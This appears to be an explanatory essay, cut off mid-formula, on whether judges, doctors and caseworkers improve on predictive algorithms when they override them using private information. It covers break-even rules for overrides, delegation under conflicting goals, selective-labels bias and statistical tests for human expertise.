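# Private human information and whether people improve on algorithms by overriding them

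## What does it mean for a person to know something the model does not?

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case to estimate how likely some outcome is. Some models are short checklists that can be scored by hand, and others are machine-learning programs fitted to large sets of past cases. Courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again if released. Child-welfare agencies use them to estimate whether a report of maltreatment will end with a child's removal from home, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will get worse. In most of these settings, a judge, call screener or doctor sees the estimate but makes the final decision and may depart from the estimate.

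The usual reason for leaving a decision with a person is that the person may know something relevant that the model never received. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out that the freedom to depart from an algorithm can add valuable private information, but can also bring back the biases and mistakes that led people to adopt the algorithm. Finding out which of these happens requires a careful definition of private information, because people also disagree with models for other reasons.

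### One patient, one score

Suppose an emergency department uses a model to estimate a patient's chance of falling seriously ill within a week if sent home. The model's inputs are age, pulse, blood pressure, blood tests and the number of earlier admissions. The estimate, called a risk score, is 4% for a 58-year-old man. The hospital has set the software to recommend admission above a threshold of 10% and discharge below it, so it recommends sending him home. But the doctor has watched him cross the waiting room, grey and sweating, stopping twice for breath, and admits him. This is an override, a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The doctor's authority to override the model is called discretion.

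The notation here follows Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. X is the recorded inputs, V is the private information (facts or impressions that the person has and the model's inputs lack), and Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the man falls ill and 0 if he does not. The risk score is a function of X alone, while the doctor's own estimate can draw on the score, X and V. Their V also varies with the decision-maker, since two doctors at the same bedside may notice different things. Computer scientists tend to use the term "unobservables" instead. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) uses it for features that influence the outcome but are unavailable to the model. The person may be able to see only some of these features.

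V might help because any rule based on X alone must give the same forecast to everyone with the same X. Recht (2025) shows in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that the best such forecast under the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) is the rate at which the outcome occurs in that group. Suppose 1,000 patients share our man's X and 40 of them fall ill. The best forecast from X alone is then 4%. Now suppose 50 of the 1,000 look as he does, and 20 of those 50 fall ill. Their risk is 40%, while the risk among the other 950 is about 2%. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart lowers the Brier score from 0.038 to 0.032, and a doctor who admits the 50 catches 20 of the 40 cases.

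V is informative when P(Y = 1 | X, V) differs from P(Y = 1 | X). *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) notes, in a proof about what an algorithm should show its user, that such information cannot increase the expected squared error of someone who updates correctly. Most of the trouble arises because real doctors may not update correctly.

Researchers use "complementarity" or "synergy" to mean that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) expresses this as two inequalities: the final decision must be correct more often than the model's answer, and more often than the person's unaided answer. If a doctor is right 70% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a model that is right 85% of the time, only the second inequality holds. The model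 has helped the doctor, but the hospital would have made fewer errors by following the model.

A person and a model working on the same case do not necessarily achieve complementarity. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) credits Hemmer and colleagues with naming two possible sources of it: differences in information and differences in the ability to process the same information. Only the first concerns private information, V, and whether it produces a gain depends on how much V reveals and how well the person uses it.

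### The professor with the broken leg

The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl's main conclusion was that a statistical formula predicts at least as well as a clinician's informal judgement when a question has a few possible answers and the body of data is fixed. But he allowed for exceptions, and Recht recounts the one that became famous. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a certain Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. An observer who knows about the leg lowers the estimate to near zero, while the table still gives 90%.

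Almost nobody who hears this story sides with the table. Part of the reason is that broken legs are rare, so whoever compiled the table would have had few Fridays with a broken leg to learn from and little reason to add a column for them. A broken leg is also decisive, so the observer does not have to weigh it against the professor's taste in films or the weather. And any two observers would agree that the leg is broken, without needing special insight.

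The impressions people form at work are usually weaker on at least one of these counts. Others can see fairly easily that the patient is grey and breathless, but in the example his appearance moves the estimate from 4% to 40%, which is far from certain, and another doctor might have thought him merely tired. A judge's feeling that a defendant seems unreliable fails on all three counts, because such feelings are common, they decide little, and nobody else can inspect them. They may still carry information, but the example of the professor's leg doesn't show that they do.

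Meehl did not think the example gave clinicians a general licence to override the table. Once a clinician's hunch has become a definite guess, he wrote, "we can check up on him actuarially". That means collecting the cases the clinician said were different and counting how often the guess was right. If the clinician was right less often than the table, Meehl advised ignoring the clinician.

Campagner and colleagues turn the broken-leg story into a formal condition. It holds when there is some chance that the outcome occurs after the model says no and the person says yes, and some chance that it doesn't occur after the model says yes and the person says no. This is much weaker than the story suggests. If the model sometimes errs in both directions, a person who answered by tossing a coin would meet the condition, because some tosses would happen to correct the model. Meeting it therefore shows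 that the model makes errors a person could fix, but not that the person can tell which answers are wrong.

As Recht reads Meehl, the comparison assumes that clinician and formula have the same data, which would rule out V by design and leave the broken leg untested. But in some of the studies Meehl reviewed, the people had more data than the formula. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of one such study, in which Sarbin compared forecasts of first-quarter grades for 162 students entering the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The counsellors had both numbers plus further test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with the student, and their forecasts were no better. One small study from before the war is weak evidence,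 but it does show that people can have more information without making use of it.

### How information comes to be private

Often the model lacks a fact because nobody recorded it. A physician can perceive a change in a patient's emotional state by looking and listening, and a worker on a child-maltreatment hotline hears what the caller says, while the models in these cases use monitoring data or administrative records. Holstein and colleagues, who give these examples, add that models lack such impressions partly because they are hard to capture as structured data.

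In other cases the fact is on file, but the model's designers left it out, so it is private only in the sense that the model did not use it. Holstein and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a comatose patient will recover after cardiac arrest from EEG signals, the electrical activity of the brain. The physician can also read the patient's other test results. In the bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, the version of the risk tool used from 2016 to early 2020 added up points for things like age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. The judge received the score on a sheet that also gave a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's residence and remarks from a pretrial officer, none of which entered the score. One such sheet described a homeless defendant with signs of mental illness. The judges generally decided from the sheet before speaking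 to anyone, so most of their private information was printed on it.

The boundary between these two situations changes over time. Recht observes that "machine-readable" meant something very different in 1954 than in 2025, because health records are now electronic and language models can process them. A nurse's free-text remark that a points-based score could not use may be an ordinary input for a newer model.

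Timing also produces private information. The model works from data drawn at a certain moment, which does not include anything that happens later. Professor Glotz's broken leg is one example, since he broke it after the table was complete. Much of what student advisers learn is also too recent to be in the data. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines an advising programme at Georgia State University that began with students who entered in 2016. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings, in which they heard about money troubles and personal circumstances, while the algorithmic tools relied on administrative data. A student who loses a job in October can tell an adviser that week, but the grades that reflect it don't arrive until December.

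Finally, law or policy may deliberately keep a fact, such as race, out of the model. The bail sheet printed the defendant's race and gender, though the score used neither. If a legislature or an agency has barred a characteristic from the model, a judge who lets it influence an override is undoing that choice, and showing that the override made the prediction more accurate would not be much of a defence.

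People are often unsure which of the facts they know are private. The hotline workers in the interviews cited by Holstein and colleagues did not know what the model had taken into account. In the emergency department, a doctor who raises the estimate because of a fast pulse adds no information, because pulse is already in X. The pallor is harder to classify because it may partly reflect low blood pressure, which is also in X. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) represents this overlap with a coefficient for the share of the model's information that is redundant given what the person knows. The coefficient runs from zero (no overlap) to one (complete overlap), and realistic cases fall in between.

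### Disagreement without private information

A person can override a model without any V, most simply by weighing the same inputs differently. For example, a bail judge may think that being on parole should raise a defendant's risk score more than it does. Angelova and colleagues note that this could make decisions better or worse, because many pretrial scores are deliberately simple and only roughly approximate the true risk given X. If the judge's weighting is better, the court could get the same improvement in every case by fixing the formula.

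The person may also have a different goal. Two judges can rank every defendant exactly as the score does and still override it at different rates, because one accepts more risk in exchange for more releases. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, give the example of bankers who consider their relationship with a client as well as the chance of default. They also describe a subtler mismatch, in which the model and the person only appear to be predicting the same thing. One hospital tool predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. A doctor judging need will disagree with the tool about some patients even when both draw on the same information in the same way.

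Judgements also contain noise, which is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. The same doctor might send the same patient home on Monday and admit him on Friday at the end of a long shift. Angelova and colleagues mention evidence that a local football team's result can affect judges. They classify this as non-predictive private information, which fits their definition because the judge knows the score and the algorithm does not. It seems more natural to call it noise, because it concerns the judge's week and not the defendant. The boundary is not sharp. A doctor's impression of a patient is about the case, but if it turns out to be unrelated to Y, its effect on decisions is also noise.

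### What an override rate leaves out

In the bail court, judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases, including 12% of the cases where it was to release and 54% of those where it was to detain. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also lists several studies that report frequent overrides. Experts may override a model because they know something it does not or because they are stubborn, and override rates alone do not distinguish the two.

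How often people override a model does not show whether they know something it doesn't. Four doctors could each override a discharge model in 10 of 100 cases for different reasons. One has noticed how the ten patients look, another thinks the model gives too little weight to age, a third admits anyone near the threshold because the hospital fears lawsuits, and the fourth is tired and inconsistent. Campagner and colleagues distinguish corrective overriding, where the person was right and the model wrong, from detrimental overriding, where the reverse was true. A simple count adds the two together. The same problem appears in the bail data, where Angelova and colleagues found that judges who did better than the algorithm and judges who did worse overrode it at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

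Sorting overrides by whether they proved right would be a start, but the necessary outcomes are often missing (nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released), and a correct override may come more from a better reading of X than from anything in V. This method also misses private information that never produces an override. If the doctor notices something that doubles the patient's estimated risk from 4% to 8%, the risk is still under the threshold, and the patient goes home as recommended.

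## When does private information let a team beat the algorithm alone?

A doctor who notices something the model never received will not automatically make better decisions than the model. The argument for letting the doctor override it has five premises:

1. The private information V helps predict the outcome Y even for someone who already knows the recorded inputs X.
2. The person perceives V accurately.
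3. The person overrides the model only where V warrants it.
4. If the person also overrides in other cases, the gains from the warranted overrides exceed the losses from the rest.
5. The person and the model pursue the same goal.

The fourth premise is unnecessary if a person overrides the algorithm only with good reason. Few people are that disciplined, so in practice the argument usually depends on how the gains from overriding compare with the losses.

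*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to measure how much V could add. It compares the best average payoff an ideal decision-maker could get from the existing decisions or predictions alone with the best they could get by also using V. The difference is an upper limit on the gain from V, however the real person reasons. In one example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella loses 100 points if caught in the rain without it and 50 if they carry it on a dry day, so carrying it is the better choice when the chance of rain is above one third. A barometer that moved the forecast between 5% and 20% would predict rain better than the forecast alone, but it would have no value for this decision because the person would leave the umbrella at home either way.

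V can also be worth more alongside the model's information than on its own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a very rare disease that doctors treat only once its probability passes a threshold. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, and the model's laboratory finding and the doctor's bedside finding each independently multiply the odds by 30. Either finding raises the probability to about 3%, and the two together raise it to 47%. If the treatment threshold is 20%, neither finding is enough to justify treatment by itself, but both together are.

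### Why extra information can hurt

A 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good seems to settle the question in the person's favour. It shows that a decision-maker with coherent preferences never expects to do better by ignoring free evidence than by looking at it first. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. David Blackwell's theorem of the early 1950s extends the idea to comparisons between sources of information. If one source contains everything in another, an ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the first, whatever the decision.

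In the proof of Good's result, u(a, Y) is the payoff from action a when the outcome is Y. Without V, the best average payoff is max over a of E[u(a, Y)]. With V, the decision-maker can choose a separate action for each value of V, so the best average payoff is E[max over a of E[u(a, Y) | V]]. This is at least as large as the payoff without V, because the decision-maker can still take the same action for every value of V.

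Real people may not know when to take that option. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example of a gamble that wins 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other, so it is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 60%. The chance starts at 50%, so the right choice is to decline. A signal then either rules out a win or is mildly encouraging. An encouraging signal should raise the chance to 56%, which is still too low. Someone who overreacts and raises it to 62.5% takes the gamble, loses 1.9 on average each time, and would have been better off without the signal.

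Underreacting to private information is safer than overreacting to it. Whitmeyer credits Morris and Shin, and later Braghieri, with showing that people who move only part of the way towards the correct estimate may waste information but never end up worse off than with none. A doctor who gives private impressions too much weight, however, can do worse than the model. Even a doctor who underreacts may do worse with a richer signal than with a simpler one. Whitmeyer proves that, within a broad class of ways to revise beliefs, only Bayes' rule ensures that more information never hurts and sometimes helps.

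Good's result can also fail for people who make no errors of this kind. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a judge who can say only that a defendant's risk is between 5% and 20%.

### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no recommendations and both kinds of error are equally bad. If a person overrides n cases and the model was wrong in w of them, the overrides correct w errors and create n − w new ones, so the number of correct decisions changes by 2w − n. Overriding therefore helps only if the model was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. A model can be right 80% of the time overall and still be wrong in most of the cases that a well-informed person chooses to override.

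Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. In 40 cases a decisive private fact exists, and the model is wrong in 36 of them. A person who overrides the model in exactly those 40 cases corrects 36 errors and creates 4, which raises the number of correct decisions to 832.

Now suppose the same person also overrides 100 of the other 960 cases at random. The model is right in 796 of the 960, or 83%, so these overrides create about 83 errors and correct about 17. That is a net loss of 66, and the total falls to 766. The person noticed every decisive fact and interpreted each one well, yet the team did worse than the model alone. About 49 random overrides would have canceled the gain.

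With 30 unwarranted overrides, the total would be about 812. The team would still beat the model, and more than half of its overrides would be right, but it would do better without those 30. A good overall record can therefore hide a type of override that should stop. CogSci Summaries, a collection of reading notes, quotes a 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl on this problem: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

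The one-half rule changes when one error is worse than the other. Let M be the cost of a missed case and F the cost of a false alarm, and let p be the share of overridden cases in which the outcome occurs. Changing "no" to "yes" saves M in a share p of the cases and costs F in the rest, so it pays when

p > F / (F + M).

Changing "yes" to "no" is worthwhile when 1 − p > M / (F + M). The two thresholds add up to one, so making an override easier to justify in one direction makes it harder to justify in the other.

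The emergency department's 10% threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless admission. Overriding a discharge therefore helps on balance if more than 10% of the patients admitted this way would have fallen ill. Overriding an admission helps only if more than 90% of the patients sent home would have stayed well. The doctor who admits the 50 grey, breathless men is right about 20 of them and wrong about 30, which would do net harm if both errors were equally bad. But if a needless admission counts as one unit of harm, the 20 correct admissions prevent 180 units and the 30 needless ones add 30, for a net reduction of 150.

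That figure assumes the doctor perceives V accurately. Suppose instead the doctor spots 40 of the 50 men and wrongly sees the same signs in 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 men admitted, about 18, or 13%, would have fallen ill. The net gain drops to 45. The signs are as predictive as before, but most of the men the doctor admits do not have them.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that overriding an algorithm only when very confident can make predictions worse. This is true even for someone whose confidence is well calibrated, meaning that events the person gives a 95% chance happen 95% of the time. For example, suppose a doctor gives 100 patients a 95% chance of falling ill, and 95 of them do. The model also predicts illness for 92 of these patients, all of whom fall ill, but not for the other 8, of whom only 3 do. If the doctor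 overrides the model for those 8, 5 of the overrides are mistakes, even though the doctor's confidence is accurate across all 100 patients.

Their theorem applies more generally, to any fixed rule that turns two calibrated forecasts into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following whichever party is more confident. Unless the rule practically always follows the same party, it does worse than the weaker party in some settings. The exception is complete certainty, so one party can safely correct errors that are obvious beyond doubt. This worst-case result does not show that such rules usually fail. A team can do better if it has data on who tends to be right when the two disagree, which the break-even rule also requires.

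### Can a conversation bring out enough?

People often defend human judgement by pointing out that no list of inputs could be complete. The surgeon Atul Gawande wrote that "No formula can take into account the infinite range of such exceptional events." Iakovlev and Liang (2024) open *The Value of Context* with this passage, then ask how much such exceptional facts are worth on average.

In their model, a set of yes-or-no facts describes each person, and an unknown function turns those facts into the quantity of interest, such as how ill a patient is. The algorithm and the human evaluator both see standard facts, such as laboratory results. The algorithm also sees a large share of the remaining facts, the same ones for every patient. The human sees a smaller share, but can learn different facts about different patients by talking to them. Iakovlev and Liang generously assume that the conversation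 brings out whichever facts serve the patient best. Both evaluators then average correctly over everything still unknown. The "value of context" is how much better off the patient is when the evaluator hears those chosen facts than when the evaluator sees only the standard ones.

The value of context can be large. Suppose severity is high when fact 1 matches fact 2 and low when it doesn't. If the evaluator sees only fact 1, the best estimate is in the middle, and learning fact 2 reveals the severity. But Iakovlev and Liang prove that the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of facts grows, if nobody knows in advance how the nonstandard facts bear on the answer and if adding more facts doesn't make the outcome more predictable overall.

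In the proof, increasing the number of nonstandard facts has two opposing effects. If there are 20 facts and the patient can reveal up to two, there are 211 possible disclosures, and having more to choose from raises the value of the best one. But after the patient reveals two facts, the evaluator must still average over the 262,144 possible combinations of the other 18. Averages over so many combinations are nearly identical, so even the best disclosure hardly changes the estimate. As the number of facts grows, the effect of averaging outweighs the benefit of having more disclosures to choose from.

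If the human sees 10% of the facts and the algorithm sees 90%, then under mild conditions a patient who wants an accurate evaluation should choose the algorithm once there are at least 14 facts. A risk-averse job applicant whose wage will equal the evaluation should choose the human, because an evaluator with less information gives less extreme evaluations.

The comparison so far is between a human and an algorithm, but an override involves both. Iakovlev and Liang also offer an interpretation closer to overriding, in which the algorithm takes the standard facts as inputs and a human supervisor points out extra ones. On that interpretation, the extra facts would seldom change the forecast much.

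The result relies heavily on the assumption that nobody knows what the extra facts mean, which Iakovlev and Liang call a strong assumption. Doctors do know, for example, that grey skin and breathlessness are bad signs. In Iakovlev and Liang's own counterexample, a patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease, and telling the doctor can change the estimate a great deal. The result can also fail when so few facts matter that one conversation can cover them all, and their model leaves out information that only a human can obtain. The result is a good reply to the general argument that the algorithm must have missed something, but it has little force against someone who can name the missing fact and explain why it matters.

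### When the informed person wants something else

A person may read V perfectly and use it for a purpose the organisation does not share. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, works out when the organisation should let such a person decide anyway. Xu's main illustration is a child-welfare agency whose social worker investigates too few reports because investigating is a burden. The agency sees the algorithm's estimate and can either act on it or leave the decision to the worker. The worker sees the same estimate plus a private signal with two possible values, and updates correctly on it.

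Suppose the agency wants to investigate whenever the risk is above 20%, but the worker will do so only above 35%. Xu calls the range between these figures the disagreement interval. Xu proves that handing over the decision is strictly better than acting on the estimate if and only if the worker's two possible conclusions fall on opposite sides of this interval, with one below 20% and the other above 35%. The worker then makes the same choice the agency would have made with the same information.

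Suppose the worker assesses 200 reports, reaching the lower conclusion on half and the higher one on the other half. The agency's 20% cutoff implies that missing a case is four times as bad as investigating needlessly, so a needless investigation counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as four.

| Algorithm's estimate | Worker's two possible conclusions | Cost if the agency investigates all 200 | Cost if the worker decides |
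|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% or 45% | 150 | 75 |
| 25% | 18% or 32% | 150 | 200 |
| 40% | 38% or 42% | 120 | 120 |
| 40% | 30% or 50% | 120 | 170 |
| 40% | 10% or 70% | 120 | 70 |

In the second row, the worker's information has some value because an agency that had it would close the 18% reports and investigate the 32% ones. But the worker closes both groups, so the agency does better by ignoring the signal and investigating everything.

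The last three rows illustrate Xu's more surprising finding, that a better-informed worker can make delegation worse. With a very weak signal, the worker investigates every report, as the agency would. With a moderately informative signal, the worker has grounds to close the 30% reports, which the agency would want to investigate. Delegating is better than acting on the estimate alone only when the signal is strong. If the agency can keep the decision, giving the worker more information never hurts the agency, because it can always act on the estimate instead.

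A rule that a human must always decide removes that protection. Xu reads Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which calls for effective human oversight of high-risk systems, as such a rule. That is a strict reading, because oversight could also mean the power to stop a system without deciding every case. Still, whenever the two parties' cutoffs differ and the worker's signal is imperfect, requiring the worker to decide does worse at some estimates than acting on the algorithm.

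The agency may even do better by giving the worker a less informative score. If the worker would readily investigate any report with a high score and a worrying call, the agency can give some lower-risk reports the high score too, until the worker is only just willing to investigate. Xu acknowledges that people who detected this design might stop trusting the score. The agency would also need to know the worker's cutoff and the quality of the worker's information, which Xu's model assumes it does.

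Xu also assumes that the worker gets the signal without effort. Senkov's dissertation studies experts who have to gather their own information. It finds that an employer who leans towards one action does best to choose an expert who leans slightly less towards it, because a less certain expert has more reason to investigate. An agency inclined to investigate nearly every report might learn more from an undecided worker who phones the child's school before deciding.

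## How can anyone tell whether an override used private information?

Meehl's advice to check a clinician's hunches against what happened works only if the outcome can be observed, and often the decision itself prevents that. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have missed a hearing or been arrested again, so court records contain these outcomes only for defendants who were released. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call such data selectively labelled, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem also affects many other decisions that screen people in or out. A lender, for example, never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

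### Why the records mislead

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases. The algorithm recommends release for the 800 defendants with low scores and detention for the 200 with high scores. The judge also releases 800 defendants, but a different set of 800.

| Defendants | Number | Would commit misconduct if released | Misconduct in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, judge releases | 700 | 70 | 70 |
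| Low score, judge detains | 100 | 42 | unknown |
| High score, judge releases | 100 | 18 | 18 |
| High score, judge detains | 100 | 50 | unknown |

Of the 800 people the judge released, 88 committed misconduct, or 11%. If the judge had followed every recommendation, all 800 low-score defendants would have gone free and 112 of them, or 14%, would have committed misconduct, so the overrides helped. But an analyst has only the last column. The obvious estimate of the algorithm's rate uses the 700 low-score defendants the judge released. Of those, 70 committed misconduct, or 10%, which wrongly makes the algorithm look better than the judge.

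The estimate is too low because the judge used private information to detain 100 low-score defendants who were riskier than their scores implied, and those defendants are missing from the records. If the judge had picked those 100 at random, the records would look exactly the same, but about 10 of them would have committed misconduct if released, the algorithm's true rate would have been 10%, and the overrides would have done harm.

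Without further assumptions, the algorithm's rate could be anything from 9%, if none of the 100 would have committed misconduct, to 21%, if all of them would have. Angelova and colleagues applied this best-case and worst-case reasoning to the 62 judges in their bail data and found that the share who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### Starting from the most lenient judge

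Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, called contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. It also requires the court to assign cases to judges at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

The analyst begins with the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, 760 with low risk scores and 140 with high ones, so the records show the outcomes for all 900. The analyst removes the 100 with the highest scores, leaving 800, the same number that the stricter judge in the table released. If 94 of the 760 low-score defendants and 10 of the 40 remaining high-score defendants committed misconduct, the algorithm's misconduct rate is 104 out of 800, or 13%. The comparison now correctly shows that the stricter judge, with a rate of 11%, did better than the algorithm.

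The 13% is still below the algorithm's true rate of 14% because the lenient judge had already detained 40 low-score defendants, 18 of whom would have committed misconduct, and contraction cannot return them to the released group. The estimate therefore reflects both the algorithm and some of the lenient judge's own knowledge. This matters little if the lenient judge detains few people, or mostly detains people whom the algorithm would detain too. The estimate is also unreliable if the lenient judge has heard few cases, and the method cannot evaluate any release rate above that judge's own.

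*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and describes several later approaches. One fills in a missing outcome as bad when several decision-makers consistently reject that kind of case. This is of little use for evaluating overrides, because it assumes that the decision-makers were right. Another uses the differences between decision-makers to narrow the range of possible answers, but not to a single answer. A third works only if the organisation can still make some decisions in order to learn from them, as a lender might by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse.

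### The same release rate, and a line drawn to 100%

Both judges in the example are compared with a version of the algorithm that releases as many people as the stricter judge does. This prevents the analyst from mistaking strictness for skill. Suppose the algorithm's misconduct rate is 14% when it releases the safest 80% of defendants and 12% when it releases the safest 70%. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking exactly but releases only 70% will override many release recommendations and have a misconduct rate of 12%. This judge would seem to have private information if compared with the algorithm at an 80% release rate, but does no better than the algorithm at 70%.

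Angelova and colleagues therefore measure each judge's performance as

misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share.

A negative number means the judge ranked defendants better than the algorithm did. Calculating the second term requires the misconduct rate among everyone whose score falls below a given cutoff, including people no one released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) explains the solution with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everybody. If the court assigns cases at random, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants is very close to the rate for all defendants.

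Real courts may have no judge who releases every low-score defendant, but the other judges' results can be used to estimate the misconduct rate under full release. In the example, the stricter judge releases 87.5% of low-score defendants, and 10% of those released commit misconduct. The lenient judge releases 95%, and 12.4% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the true figure. Angelova and colleagues fitted such lines to the results of all 62 judges at a series of risk-score cutoffs to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each release rate.

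The estimate depends on the shape of the line. For all defendants together, a straight line gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, while a more flexible fit gave 13.5%. That difference is noticeable when a judge and an algorithm may differ by only a few points. The line can also mislead if leniency is correlated with skill. For example, if the most lenient judges are poor at choosing whom to detain, their misconduct rates will be too high for their release rates, which makes the line too steep and the algorithm look worse than it is. Many of the judges released a large share of low-score defendants, though, so the lines did not have to extend far beyond the data. The method also does not require judges to be equally good at prediction, as some older techniques in effect do.

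Random assignment needs checking too. The court in this study ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, and a night shift may bring different arrests from a weekday morning. The researchers compared judges within the same shifts and periods and found that the judges' caseloads looked alike on every recorded characteristic.

A judge's goals are harder to check. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024), in a report on whether New York City judges make systematic mistakes about who will miss a court date, notes that what looks like a mistake may reflect information the researchers lack, or preferences they don't know about, such as leniency towards younger defendants or people with unusual family circumstances. A judge who frees a man with a 20% risk of misconduct because he has small children, and detains another man with a 15% risk, knowingly accepts a higher misconduct rate.

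Angelova and colleagues can partly address the possibility that judges have other goals, since the law in their court allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also found similar results when they repeated the comparison for missed hearings and new arrests separately, for a measure that weights offences by their social cost, and within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. A judge could still look unskilled by acting on some other concern that applies across these groups, for instance that a defendant will lose a job.

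The comparison also treats a defendant's risk as fixed and release as the judge's choice, and neither is quite true. A judge can order drug treatment or supervision, and if these reduce misconduct, the judge will appear to have predicted well. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* adds that a judge often sets bail, which the defendant may or may not pay. A judge's release rate therefore depends partly on what defendants can afford.

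### Swapping decisions between identical cases

A judge who beats the algorithm at the same release rate may have used private information, or may only have weighed the recorded inputs better. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that rules out the second explanation by comparing cases with the same recorded inputs.

Suppose two emergency patients have identical X, and a doctor admits one and discharges the other. No rule based on X could have told them apart. If the doctor used only X, the choice between them was chance, and it should be unrelated to which of them later fell ill. The test therefore tries to reject the hypothesis that the doctor's decision is independent of Y given X.

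The analyst pairs up patients with the same X and counts the errors in the doctor's real decisions, where an error means admitting someone who stays well or discharging someone who falls ill. The analyst then tosses a coin for each pair and swaps the two patients' decisions if it lands heads. After going through all the pairs, the analyst counts the errors again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how many errors to expect from a doctor who cannot tell the patients in a pair apart. The p-value is effectively the share of the swapped versions that have fewer errors than the real one, with ties settled by another coin toss.

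Here are 20 such pairs:

| Type of pair | Pairs | Errors in each pair | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision for both patients | 9 | varies | no change |
| Different decisions, same outcome | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different decisions, doctor admits the one who falls ill | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Different decisions, doctor discharges the one who falls ill | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Only the last eight pairs can change the total. A doctor with only X to go on has an even chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all eight right is 1 in 256, and the chance of getting exactly seven right, as this doctor did, is 8 in 256. Counting half of the results that tie this doctor's score gives 5 in 256, or about 2%. Most analysts would conclude that the doctor knew something about these patients that X did not contain.

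Only eight of the 20 pairs counted toward the test. A doctor with real but modest insight could easily have got five of the eight right, which would not be enough to show that insight. A negative result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the person has no private information.

### A person can pass the test and still predict badly

Alur and colleagues stress that their test does not measure accuracy. They illustrate this with an outcome that is the sum of a recorded part and a private part, Y = X + V, plus some noise. For a simple numerical case, let X be either 5 or −5, let V be either 1 or −1, and leave out the noise. An algorithm that sees only X predicts X, so it is always off by 1. An expert who sees both parts but uses only their signs predicts 2 when both are positive, −2 when both are negative, and 0 when they differ. When X is 5 and V is 1, the outcome is 6 and this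 expert predicts 2. The expert is always off by 4, so the expert's average squared error is 16, compared with 1 for the algorithm.

A second expert, who uses only the sign of X, predicts 1 or −1 and has an average squared error of 17. The two experts are almost equally inaccurate. But among cases where X is 5, the first expert's forecast reveals V exactly, so anyone who combined it with the algorithm's forecast could predict Y perfectly, whereas the second expert's forecast adds nothing to the algorithm's. Given enough cases, the swap test can distinguish the two experts, but a comparison of their accuracy hardly can. When Alur and colleagues applied the swap test to emergency physicians treating patients with internal bleeding, the physicians passed, although a simple risk score was arguably more accurate than they were.

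The analyst also has to decide what counts as "the same". Alur and colleagues allow X to be the algorithm's prediction instead of its inputs, which makes pairs much easier to find. But two patients can both have a 4% risk score, one because of age and the other because of blood pressure. A doctor who weighs blood pressure better than the model does could pass that version of the test without any private information. Passing it shows that the person could add something to this particular model, but the analyst has to pair on the inputs to learn whether the person could add something to any model built from them.

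Exact matches on many inputs are rare, so analysts may have to pair patients who are merely similar, and then a small difference in X might explain both the decision and the outcome. Alur and colleagues bound the resulting risk of a false positive. With L pairs, K swapped versions and a chosen significance level α, it is at most

α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1),

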